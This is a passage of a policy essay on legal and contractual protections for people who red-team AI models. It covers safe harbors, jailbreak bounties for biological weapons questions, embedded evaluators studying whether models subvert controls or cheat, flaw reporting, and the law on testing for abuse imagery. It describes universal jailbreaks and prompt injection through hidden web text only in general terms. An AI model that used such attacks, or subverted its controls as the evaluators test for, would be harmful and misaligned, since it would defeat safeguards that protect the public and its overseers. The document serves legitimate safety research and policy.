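- It exempts them "on a limited basis" from terms of service and usage policies that would get in the way of the research.
- It will not sue them or report them, even for bypassing technical protections. This would stop the company from making a section 1201 claim over an extracted system prompt, the example on which the Copyright Office and NTIA disagreed.
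- If someone else takes legal action against them, it will make their good faith known, provided they ask and it has the information.

The statement does not mention account bans. A company that had exempted a tester from its usage policy would struggle to justify banning her for breaking it, but an automated system might ban her anyway, and the statement gives her no right of appeal. HackerOne offers a fairly complete legal safe harbor but only part of a technical one, in the terms of the 2024 proposal.

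The promises also cover only research "reported to us while this program is active", so a tester who sends thousands of prompts and finds nothing wrong would be wise to report that too. Another limit is that they apply only to systems the company owns or controls. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on another developer's model, the bank can promise not to sue over tests of its chatbot, but it cannot authorize tests of the underlying model, whose developer can still object.

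HackerOne also tells customers in its guidance that adopting the statement does not change which systems a program covers. A company could advertise the AI safe harbor and still exclude its chatbot from the systems it invites people to test.

### Dangerous output under HackerOne's statement

The guidance lists probing for unintended outputs and bypassing safety measures among the kinds of testing the framework protects. A tester may therefore produce harmful output, but the statement contains no rule on what to do with it afterwards.

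Its examples of conduct that may fall outside good faith come mostly from ordinary security work. They include withholding findings until someone pays, causing unnecessary damage, extracting sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product. In this context, "sensitive data" more naturally means information that the company or its users want to keep private, though a company might argue that it covers weapon instructions.

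The requirement to avoid harm to the public is more useful. If a tester published a working recipe for a poison, the company could reasonably say that she had not worked in a manner designed to avoid harm. The requirement is much harder to apply to a tester who keeps the recipe on a laptop, shows it to two colleagues or publishes half of it in a paper.

Researchers considering something the policy does not address should ask the company first. The policy does not address storing or publishing dangerous output, so a careful tester would have to ask about both. Each company would then set its own rules, deciding separately for each tester who asked.

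HackerOne has not announced which companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. Its press release names Anthropic, General Motors and Goldman Sachs only as HackerOne customers. Adopters get a badge on their program page, so testers can check before they start. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers must opt in to the AI version. After they opt in, only their HackerOne representative can turn it off.

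### IBM's policy for comparison

IBM's safe harbor (2025) covers only security flaws and keeps the word "solely", but adds IBM itself to those whom researchers must avoid harming. A study that embarrassed the company might break that condition, although the policy's specific rules are about privacy, disruption and data.

IBM limits the test itself more strictly. Researchers may use an exploit only as far as needed to confirm that a vulnerability exists, and must then stop and notify the company. Applied to a chatbot, this would work much like Belgium's proportionality rule. A tester would collect fewer dangerous outputs, but could seldom measure how often a safeguard fails.

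IBM decides how long it needs to fix a problem before the researcher may publish, and it recommends waiting at least 30 days after the fix is public. The wait gives customers time to install an update, but it does not address dangerous output.

The policy does require a researcher who comes across certain information, such as personal data, financial information or trade secrets, to stop at once and tell nobody but IBM. These categories protect people and businesses whose information is in the system, but they don't include information that is dangerous to everyone else.

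### The European code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI limits the company's discretion more than HackerOne's or IBM's terms do. The code was published on July 10, 2025, to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

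The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers developers whose models may pose "systemic risk". The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the company has already assessed. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

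Evaluators also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They can use it to find out what information the model can give about a dangerous subject without inventing a jailbreak, which would itself be dangerous. But the output may be as dangerous as what a jailbreak would produce, and someone still has to attack the public version to test whether its safeguards work.

Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against evaluators for testing or publishing. This appears to cover account bans as well as lawsuits, so it combines the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed. An evaluator keeps the protection as long as she meets five conditions:

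- She does not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- She does not intentionally access or use sensitive user data in violation of EU law. If she comes across any, she collects only what she needs, does not spread it, and deletes it as soon as the law allows.
- She does not intentionally use her access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.
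- She does not use her findings to threaten anyone. Publishing on an agreed timetable is not a threat.
- She follows the company's published disclosure procedure.

The condition on public safety comes closest to a rule about hazardous findings. It would exclude an evaluator who deliberately used the model to develop a weapon. The condition is less clear about an evaluator who gets weapon instructions to measure the risk, since that is much of what the code gives her access for. The word "intentionally" also seems to protect someone who stores the instructions carelessly and loses them.

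The code deals with dangerous publications mainly through its disclosure procedure. A company cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The delay can therefore depend on how dangerous the information is as well as on whether the company has fixed the flaw, which suits findings that stay dangerous after a fix. But the code sets no maximum for the longer delay and doesn't name anyone outside the company to approve it, so a company could use the exception to suppress an embarrassing result.

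The promise covers "the independent external evaluators", which in context means those the company has selected. Someone who jailbreaks the same model from their own account probably cannot rely on it. The code helps that person less directly, by listing bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels among the ways a company might monitor its model after release.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

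An outsider who wants to test a leading model without approval has to piece together what is allowed from the company's terms of service, security policy and reward programs. In early 2025, Klyman and colleagues wrote that the rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow researchers to jailbreak the models to assess threats to national security. Since then the companies have mostly widened the list of problems they want reported, but this does not permit every test that might uncover one.

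Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing of information systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, according to CyberScoop's January 2026 account. Researchers may do only the minimum needed to prove that the vulnerability exists, and they should not disclose its existence or details to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But a researcher who follows the policy cannot immediately announce that a safeguard fails, even if she withholds the method and output.

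OpenAI selects outside red teamers through an application process and commissions their work. Researchers of safety and misuse can apply to a separate program, according to CyberScoop. People without an invitation can report problems to OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which covers those that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they are not security vulnerabilities. The first group of scenarios it lists concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. For example, an attacker might hide text in a web page that takes control of someone's agent and makes it leak data. As with an ordinary software bug, the danger in that case lies mainly in the method and ends when OpenAI fixes the flaw.

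Google pays for reports of some attacks on its AI products through its Vulnerability Reward Program. According to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), it defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three in the program, and it sends reports of forbidden content to other channels. A jailbreak that made Gemini describe how to build a weapon would presumably count as a content problem, so the program's terms might not cover the tester's report.

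All three companies also pay or invite selected people to test for particular dangers, often confidentially. Their terms give much less guidance to a person who starts testing from her own account and finds something worse than she expected.

### A standard report for AI flaws

Safe harbors usually require testers to report what they find, but a tester may not know where to report it. In March 2025, 34 specialists in machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a common reporting system in a paper called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them, Longpre and Appel (2025), summarized the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They explained that many researchers never report flaws, or tell only one developer when other developers' models are also affected.

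The specialists designed a standard AI flaw report and a checklist for good-faith testers. They drafted legal language that companies could adopt, and recommended rewards for reporting flaws other than security holes. They also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive reports and pass them to everyone who needed to act.

The center could sort reports by tag. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives the example of Meta subscribing to reports tagged "Llama 3.3" while a government agency subscribes to anything tagged as affecting cybersecurity. A researcher would then write one report without having to guess who else used the model.

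In 2026 a group including several of the same people released a working version, FLARE-AI. They first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One system's form had 53 fields and another's had 7. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Most systems asked for the model's name but not for details developers said they needed, such as the exact version and whether the tester had used the website or another product. Longpre and colleagues also saw little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

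The FLARE-AI form begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required. The researcher can download the finished report and handle it herself, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies and public databases. If she has named a model, the software suggests its developer and other relevant organizations.

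Someone reporting a jailbreak that works on five companies' chatbots would therefore fill out one form instead of five. It is still unknown whether this speeds up repairs. The designers watched security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws and fixed the parts that confused them, but they did not measure the effect on the number of reports or how quickly companies respond, leaving that to later work. They also have not yet extended the system to flaws that spread when people modify a model or build it into other products. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because the original developer may not know who is running altered copies.

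### What to leave out of a report

A central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so the FLARE-AI software does not store reports by default, and the researcher chooses who receives them. The software cannot control what recipients do with the reports, and some recipients run public databases.

The form blocks reports of only one kind of finding, child abuse material. If a researcher answers yes to the question about it, the form directs her to the appropriate authorities and does not let her continue. The designers added this block because even possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. They describe no similar block for a nerve agent recipe. Someone reporting a recipe would answer yes to the question about bad intentions and get further questions, but she would have to decide herself whether to attach the model's answer.

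A tester could often leave the dangerous output out of her report. The developer needs the method to reproduce the failure, and can then generate the output on its own systems. A government agency or a public database may need only the fact that the safeguard failed. A standard report could separate the method, the output and the fact of the failure into parts with different recipients, much as MLCommons does with its jailbreak benchmark.

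Transluce, which tests AI systems, divides their flaws into two categories in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It treats the most severe safeguard failures as security vulnerabilities and warns developers before publishing. These include jailbreaks that work on almost any subject and weaknesses related to biological or cyber attacks. It puts most other problems with a model's behavior in a separate category, which avoids delaying a study of unreliable advice, for example. But the policy counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it has a specific, feasible fix, and some of the most dangerous findings may not have one, especially for open-weight models.

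### Companies as judges of their own testers

The companies that offer these safe harbors write the conditions and decide who has met them. A company has reasons to reject a tester who embarrasses it, and vague conditions make that easy. It can also decline to offer a safe harbor.

To limit a company's discretion, HackerOne's guidance tells customers not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith. The company and the researcher should try to agree and, if they can't, look to best practices and standards. A company may not withdraw protection retroactively after a disagreement unless there is clear evidence of bad faith. These are good rules, but they are in the guidance, not in the statement that companies adopt. HackerOne also doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over how to interpret the standards.

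Longpre and colleagues would go further by giving the decision to courts and independent reviewers. This addresses a company's bias but does less for hazardous findings, because a reviewer needs a standard to apply, and the same academics had found that researchers did not agree on whether to release prompts or results. Without a rule on storing a weapon recipe, an impartial reviewer would have to invent one after the tester had already acted.

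Some proponents doubt that voluntary promises will be enough. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre reported in 2024 that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. The three asked Congress to include AI in a proposed safe harbor for social media research, and the Stanford brief later called for policymakers to mandate safe harbors if companies refused. The 34 specialists also wanted safe harbors to be mandatory, according to Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which has campaigned for similar protection for social media researchers. State legislators have shown little sign of taking this up. In August 2026, Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found that none of the ten frontier AI bills it reviewed had a safe harbor even for security researchers who use AI models as tools.

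A law could stop companies from judging their own critics, but legislators would still have to decide how much dangerous testing to protect. Klyman and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety testing creates no additional risk. They said that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and that keeping flaws secret has long failed as a defense. This argument is more persuasive for a weakness that a company can repair than for dangerous output, which may reach people who could not have obtained it themselves. Longpre and colleagues had been more cautious a few months earlier. They expected the benefits to outweigh the risk of misuse, but accepted that others might disagree and that the question needed more evidence.

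## Testing by invitation, and what the reports leave out

Testers invited by AI companies work under much more detailed terms than uninvited testers. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered rewards to outsiders who defeat their safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and in the autumn of 2026 both arranged for evaluators to work inside their companies. The companies largely settle the question of good faith beforehand by choosing the testers and limiting what they may publish.

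### The biology jailbreak bounties

In these bug bounties, the companies mostly want universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic defines as techniques that reliably get forbidden answers no matter the question. Someone planning an attack would have many questions, so a universal jailbreak would be far more useful to them than a trick that works once.

OpenAI has announced four rounds, beginning with OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025).

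| Announced | Model | Challenge | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | Five biology questions | $25,000, later raised to $50,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | A predefined biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

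The terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) are typical. To win the top reward, a tester had to find a single prompt that, in a fresh chat, got the model to answer all ten questions without setting off moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and offered only discretionary awards for partial success.

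On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private program. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Accepted applicants sign a nondisclosure agreement before they start. OpenAI did not explain how it judges applications or when participants may publish.

In the GPT-5 round, the nondisclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication. The same restriction therefore applied to the method, the output and the fact that a safeguard failed, although these are not equally dangerous. MLCommons, by contrast, publishes the failure rates from its jailbreak benchmark.

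Anthropic's first bounty of this kind tested a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. It gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on them, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, with eight levels. It drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams earned a total of $55,000. One passed every level with a universal jailbreak and another with a "borderline-universal" one, while the other two needed several separate jailbreaks.

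Later that year Anthropic invited researchers, again through HackerOne, to attack classifiers it had not yet released. It now runs a continuing program there. Two of its aims are to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks already circulating in public and to find out whether Anthropic's own monitoring detects the attacks.

Anthropic and HackerOne published enough about the first two rounds to show how many people tried and how far they got. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its reward had doubled, but the announcement includes no results from its earlier rounds, so readers can't tell whether anyone had won it.

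### What a fixed question set limits

A fixed set of questions solves some problems that uninvited testers face. Testers do not have to think up dangerous questions themselves, and the company can prepare in advance to judge the answers. Everyone attempts the same task, so the company can also compare their methods.

But the set of questions does not prevent dangerous output. In its first bounty, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten questions in detail, so a winner would have had ten detailed answers about weapons. Under Belgium's guidance, researchers should stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, whereas this kind of bounty pays them to continue. That is defensible only because the company knows who they are and has bound them to secrecy.

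A jailbreak that gets the model to answer four of OpenAI's five questions fails the challenge, but a real attacker might need only one of those answers. If nobody wins, that suggests universal jailbreaks are hard to find, but the model may still give some dangerous answers.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Unlike a bounty hunter, who attacks a safeguard from outside, an embedded assessor works inside the company, with access to some of its staff, internal records and unreleased models. Anthropic gave a six-member METR team employee-like access in October 2026. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and considers it important that they hold no equity in the company they assess.

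Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions, which it describes as narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published soon afterward, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic had a broad right to redact, which METR described as covering any information that was not already public.

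The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended on them. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they cannot check METR's reading of it, and METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

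Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under stricter terms in an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed part of a report that Anthropic had written in August. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it redacted nothing, and the METR reviewers did not change any conclusion at its request. However, they had seen only the internal version of the report. Evaluators with deeper access learn more of what a company wants to keep secret, so a right to publish without a veto does not guarantee that the public sees more of the evidence.

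Anthropic's stated reason also shows that a company can have both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. Helping other developers move faster might be dangerous, and it would certainly hurt Anthropic's business. A reader who sees only the redaction cannot tell which reason mattered more. The same problem would arise if a company redacted a biological finding that was both hazardous and embarrassing.

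### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI set out its expectations for outside assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor published them. On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

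The four have different tasks:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside the company for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It is free to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed.
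- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Its pilot lasts six weeks.
- Goodfire is analyzing what happens inside the models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

These assessments mostly concern how models behave, not whether they will give out information about weapons. The terms still show what a company asks of outsiders when it lets them see something it considers too sensitive to release.

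Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. Transluce will get access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. It will pay for computing but not for Transluce's work.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other nonpublic information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. The second restriction could keep a serious finding entirely secret, even if Transluce could describe it without revealing anything dangerous. The public would also hear least about internal models, which it has no other way to study.

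Two other terms partly make up for this. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers will not be the only people who can read the unredacted version. It will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain its limits. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

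Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work. But like other critics, he thought the program fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce itself describes its access as not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

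### What a published report can keep

The agreements set out what a company may remove. Reporting standards list what readers need, and STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, lists six kinds of information. It was written for developers' own reports, but it is also useful for reading an outside evaluation.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a recent example. SecureBio tested OpenAI's model before its release on November 17, 2026, and published a summary on December 2. SecureBio had access to several versions with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards.

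| What STREAM asks a report to cover | What SecureBio disclosed |
|---|---|
| The threat that the test is relevant to | Biological misuse, including getting around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders |
| How the test works and how it is scored | Questions drawn from biology research and laboratory work; accuracy scores leave out questions the model refused |
| How testers drew out the model's abilities | Versions with some or all biological safeguards removed, and suggestions from OpenAI for getting the best performance |
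| The model's results | About 61% on a virology test; 69.8% on the DNA screening test with all biological safeguards removed |
| Human results for comparison | 21.6% for experts on the virology test |
| What the results mean | No distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models, but a weakness in one layer of safeguards |

None of this gives an attacker a recipe or a working jailbreak. The results show that the model has extensive knowledge of viruses, which might draw attention to it, but SecureBio's chart shows another company's model scoring about as well.

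The weakness that SecureBio found illustrates how much a report can safely disclose. With the separate classifiers switched off, leaving only the model's own training as a safeguard, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused just 2.1% of requests on the DNA screening test. Earlier models that SecureBio tested the same way refused every request.

SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, four days after it got access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary user could not have seen the problem. SecureBio still considered the problem important, because someone might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers.

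Readers of the summary learn which layer failed, how badly, and that OpenAI corrected it before release. They could judge the company's response without seeing any of the model's answers.

Companies sometimes disclose their own failures in the same way. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report revealed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. The public can learn a good deal from these figures about how reliably the company applied its safeguards, without learning how to make a weapon.

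A report on a hosted model can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks models' responses to 542 biology prompts over time. Experts wrote the prompts and sorted them into three levels of risk, so SecureBio can measure both whether a model refuses hazardous requests and whether it answers harmless ones. In early November, one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. A developer's report on a new model usually describes its safeguards at launch, so the date and exact version matter as much as the score.

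### Whether anyone has to produce the dangerous answer

A refusal test such as BioTIER only needs to record whether the model refused each prompt. Once the model starts to help, the tester has her result, so she could cut the answer off after a sentence or two and delete that text after recording the score. A complete answer would add little evidence that the safeguard does not reliably refuse.

It does matter if she wants to show that the failure is dangerous. A model can agree to help and then write something vague or wrong. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) found that many existing scoring methods exaggerated how well jailbreaks worked, and that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable.

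An expert would usually check a dangerous answer by reading it, but researchers can test harmless stand-in tasks instead. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse questions on harmless subjects, such as mathematics, for which they already had the correct answers. They then tried eight known jailbreaks on five sets of questions and compared the models' accuracy with their original accuracy.

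All of the jailbreaks got past the refusals on mathematics, but they consistently made the answers worse, reducing accuracy by as much as 92%. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded these attacks as successes, even though some of the answers were nearly useless. Nikolić and colleagues showed this without producing anything dangerous, and anyone can check a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

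This design answers the objection that if testers delete dangerous output, nobody can confirm it was harmful. A tester could show separately that a jailbreak gets past the real safeguard and that answers obtained with it remain accurate on a difficult but harmless subject. Together, the two results would be strong evidence of danger but not proof, because a jailbreak might reduce a model's accuracy more on pathogens than on algebra.

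Invited testers can get closer to proof. SecureBio measured the model's knowledge on a version without biological safeguards and measured refusals on versions that had them. Outsiders could do something similar with an open-weight model by removing its safeguards, but they have no access to an unprotected version of a hosted model.

Some safeguards are also hard to test with stand-ins. A classifier that checks a model's answers for weapon instructions isn't designed to block a harmless subject like algebra. To find out whether it works, someone has to show it dangerous text, or the developer has to train a similar classifier to block a harmless subject. The second option is safer, but the result depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real classifier.

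Output that uses a harmless stand-in can still be unsafe to publish. In some of SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced a high-risk DNA sequence with a benign one but kept helping with ways to get around screening. The output described a method, and SecureBio warned that it might also work for a dangerous sequence.

Most studies, then, don't need a complete dangerous answer. Testers can measure how often safeguards fail by counting refusals, and they can start with stand-ins to check whether a model is still useful after a jailbreak. The strongest reason to produce a complete dangerous answer is to test whether a classifier catches it, and the developer is usually best placed to run that test.

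### Containment and outside checking

Invited testing is good at limiting who sees dangerous material. METR (2026) allows only the researchers working on an evaluation to generate or see an unreleased model's answers. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, checks the backgrounds of the people it hires, and uses mock questioning to train them not to reveal secrets. Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI provides at its own offices. Few people testing a chatbot from home could match these precautions.

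Testing by invitation can also uncover problems that nobody outside could find. Only a tester with access to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers could have seen that the model itself had almost stopped refusing. More than two weeks before the public could use the model, SecureBio reported this to the people who could fix it.

Testing by invitation requires outsiders to trust the testers and, to some extent, the company that chose them. Nobody else can repeat SecureBio's tests on the unprotected version, because OpenAI has not released it. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

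Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly against relying on private judgments. She writes about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could verify, so evaluators have to use their own judgment. If the evidence stays secret, other researchers cannot use it to dispute that judgment or develop better standards.

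This objection is stronger for METR's assessment of Anthropic than for a biological refusal test. A refusal rate has a fairly clear meaning, and a second laboratory with the same prompts and model could check it. The public loses little if a recipe stays secret, as long as the failure rate and the test's design are available. METR, however, had to interpret ambiguous evidence, most of which its readers could not see. When the evidence for a disputed judgment is secret, readers have only the evaluator's reputation to rely on.

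Redaction rules would be easier to trust if they distinguished between reasons for secrecy. A company could mark each removal as protecting the public, its own business or somebody's privacy, and an independent specialist could check those marked as protecting the public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That assurance is useful, but it does not explain why a company removed something.

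A bounty participant who signs a blanket nondisclosure agreement may not be able to give even that assurance. If OpenAI did not fix a serious jailbreak, she might be the only outsider who knew, and she would have promised not to tell anyone. The company could keep prompts and answers confidential indefinitely and still let her report, after a fixed period, that a safeguard had failed and whether the company had fixed it.

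## Testing for output that is a crime to create

A company can authorize testers to jailbreak its model, but it cannot authorize them to commit a crime. This limit hardly matters for most dangerous output, because merely having a chatbot's instructions for a poison is not usually an offense in the United States. Sexual images of children are the main exception. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-made abuse images, calls them the only media that US law forbids people to create, possess or distribute. There is no equivalent for these images of the security clearance that lets some people read government secrets. A tester who gets an image generator to produce one may commit an offense as soon as the image exists, whatever her reasons. The copyright exemption that researchers sought in 2024 would not have helped her, although its supporters had said that tests might produce such material.

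Good-faith rules are mostly meant to stop harmful results from spreading. In Partnership on AI's *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Stanford researchers argue that this material does harm as soon as someone creates it, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. Their argument is most convincing for a picture of a recognizable child. It is less clearly right when the child is invented and a machine deletes the picture before anyone sees it, but a tester cannot be sure beforehand which kind of picture the system will produce.

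### What federal law forbids

Two federal statutes matter most. The child pornography law, 18 U.S.C. 2252A, covers pictures of real children, pictures altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated pictures indistinguishable from real ones. Section 1466A covers obscene images of children, including drawings and computer-generated pictures.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual images made without any real child. Congress then wrote section 1466A. According to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, section 1466A survives the ruling because it applies only to images that meet the legal standard for obscenity.

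*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that the Constitution therefore limits how prosecutors can treat images of wholly invented children. These limits offer a tester little protection, because she cannot control whether a generated face resembles a real child or whether a jury might find the picture obscene. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed, but even if the ruling stands, a right to possess such images at home would do little to protect a company's laboratory.

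Federal law has a few defenses, but none of them clearly covers a deliberate test:

- Someone charged with possession has a defense if she had fewer than three images and promptly, in good faith, destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement. She must not have let anyone else see them. This suits a person who comes across an image by accident. It does not apply to a charge of producing one, and a study that measures how often a safeguard fails could easily pass the limit.
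- Under section 2252A, a defendant can sometimes argue that nobody used a real child to make the picture. The argument is not available if the picture shows an identifiable child, and it is no defense under the obscenity statute.
- Online services must report abuse material they learn of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the law limits their liability for doing so. This protects a company that reports what its users made, but does not authorize its staff to make more.

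The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith research doesn't protect these testers either, because it applies only to charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As of September 2025, the United States had no federal protection for companies or researchers who want to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025).

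### Testing by indirect means

Testers can ask a model only for legal pictures and infer what else it could make. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, suggests that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can also combine the two. A developer might respond by removing one of those subjects from the training data, but that may not be enough. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani that in one experiment her team filtered out about 94% of the training data for a subject such as children, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. The result is preliminary, but the team tested for a dangerous ability without making anything illegal.

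Indirect tests are less useful for checking safeguards, because a filter designed to block abuse images should allow a picture of a child wearing glasses. Someone has to test the filter on the content it is meant to block. A tester can stop a chatbot after one sentence, but an image generator usually returns a finished picture, so each time the filter fails, the tester could be committing another offense.

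Thorn sends some of this work to partners authorized to store and review abuse material. If one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers must wait for the partners' feedback before improving it. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer at Thorn, said it would do more red teaming itself if it were clearer which parts were legally risky.

Few AI companies publicly discuss testing their models for child sexual abuse material, possibly for fear of legal trouble, so outsiders know little about what they do. Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and the image-sharing site Civitai, committed in 2024 to follow Thorn's safety principles, which include red teaming for this material. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for it, but did not explain how.

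If they did publish results, readers would need context, because a count of harmful outputs alone could make the most diligent company look the worst. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, points out that a company may record more harmful outputs because it has tested more or improved its detection.

### What Pfefferkorn recommends

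Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbor that lets AI companies test their models for abuse images without fear of prosecution. She told Mithani that testers now work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders accept no such limits. She also considered three weaker options:

- The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute red teaming, much as it did for security research in 2022. It could withdraw the letter at any time.
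- The president could issue an executive order. The next president could revoke it, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's orders on AI.
- Individual companies could make private agreements with the Justice Department. This might work for a few large companies, but would be impractical for a whole industry.

An offender might pose as a safety researcher to exploit a safe harbor. Pfefferkorn suggested that Congress could reduce this risk by protecting only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. This limit would be easy to check, but it would let companies decide who may test their systems.

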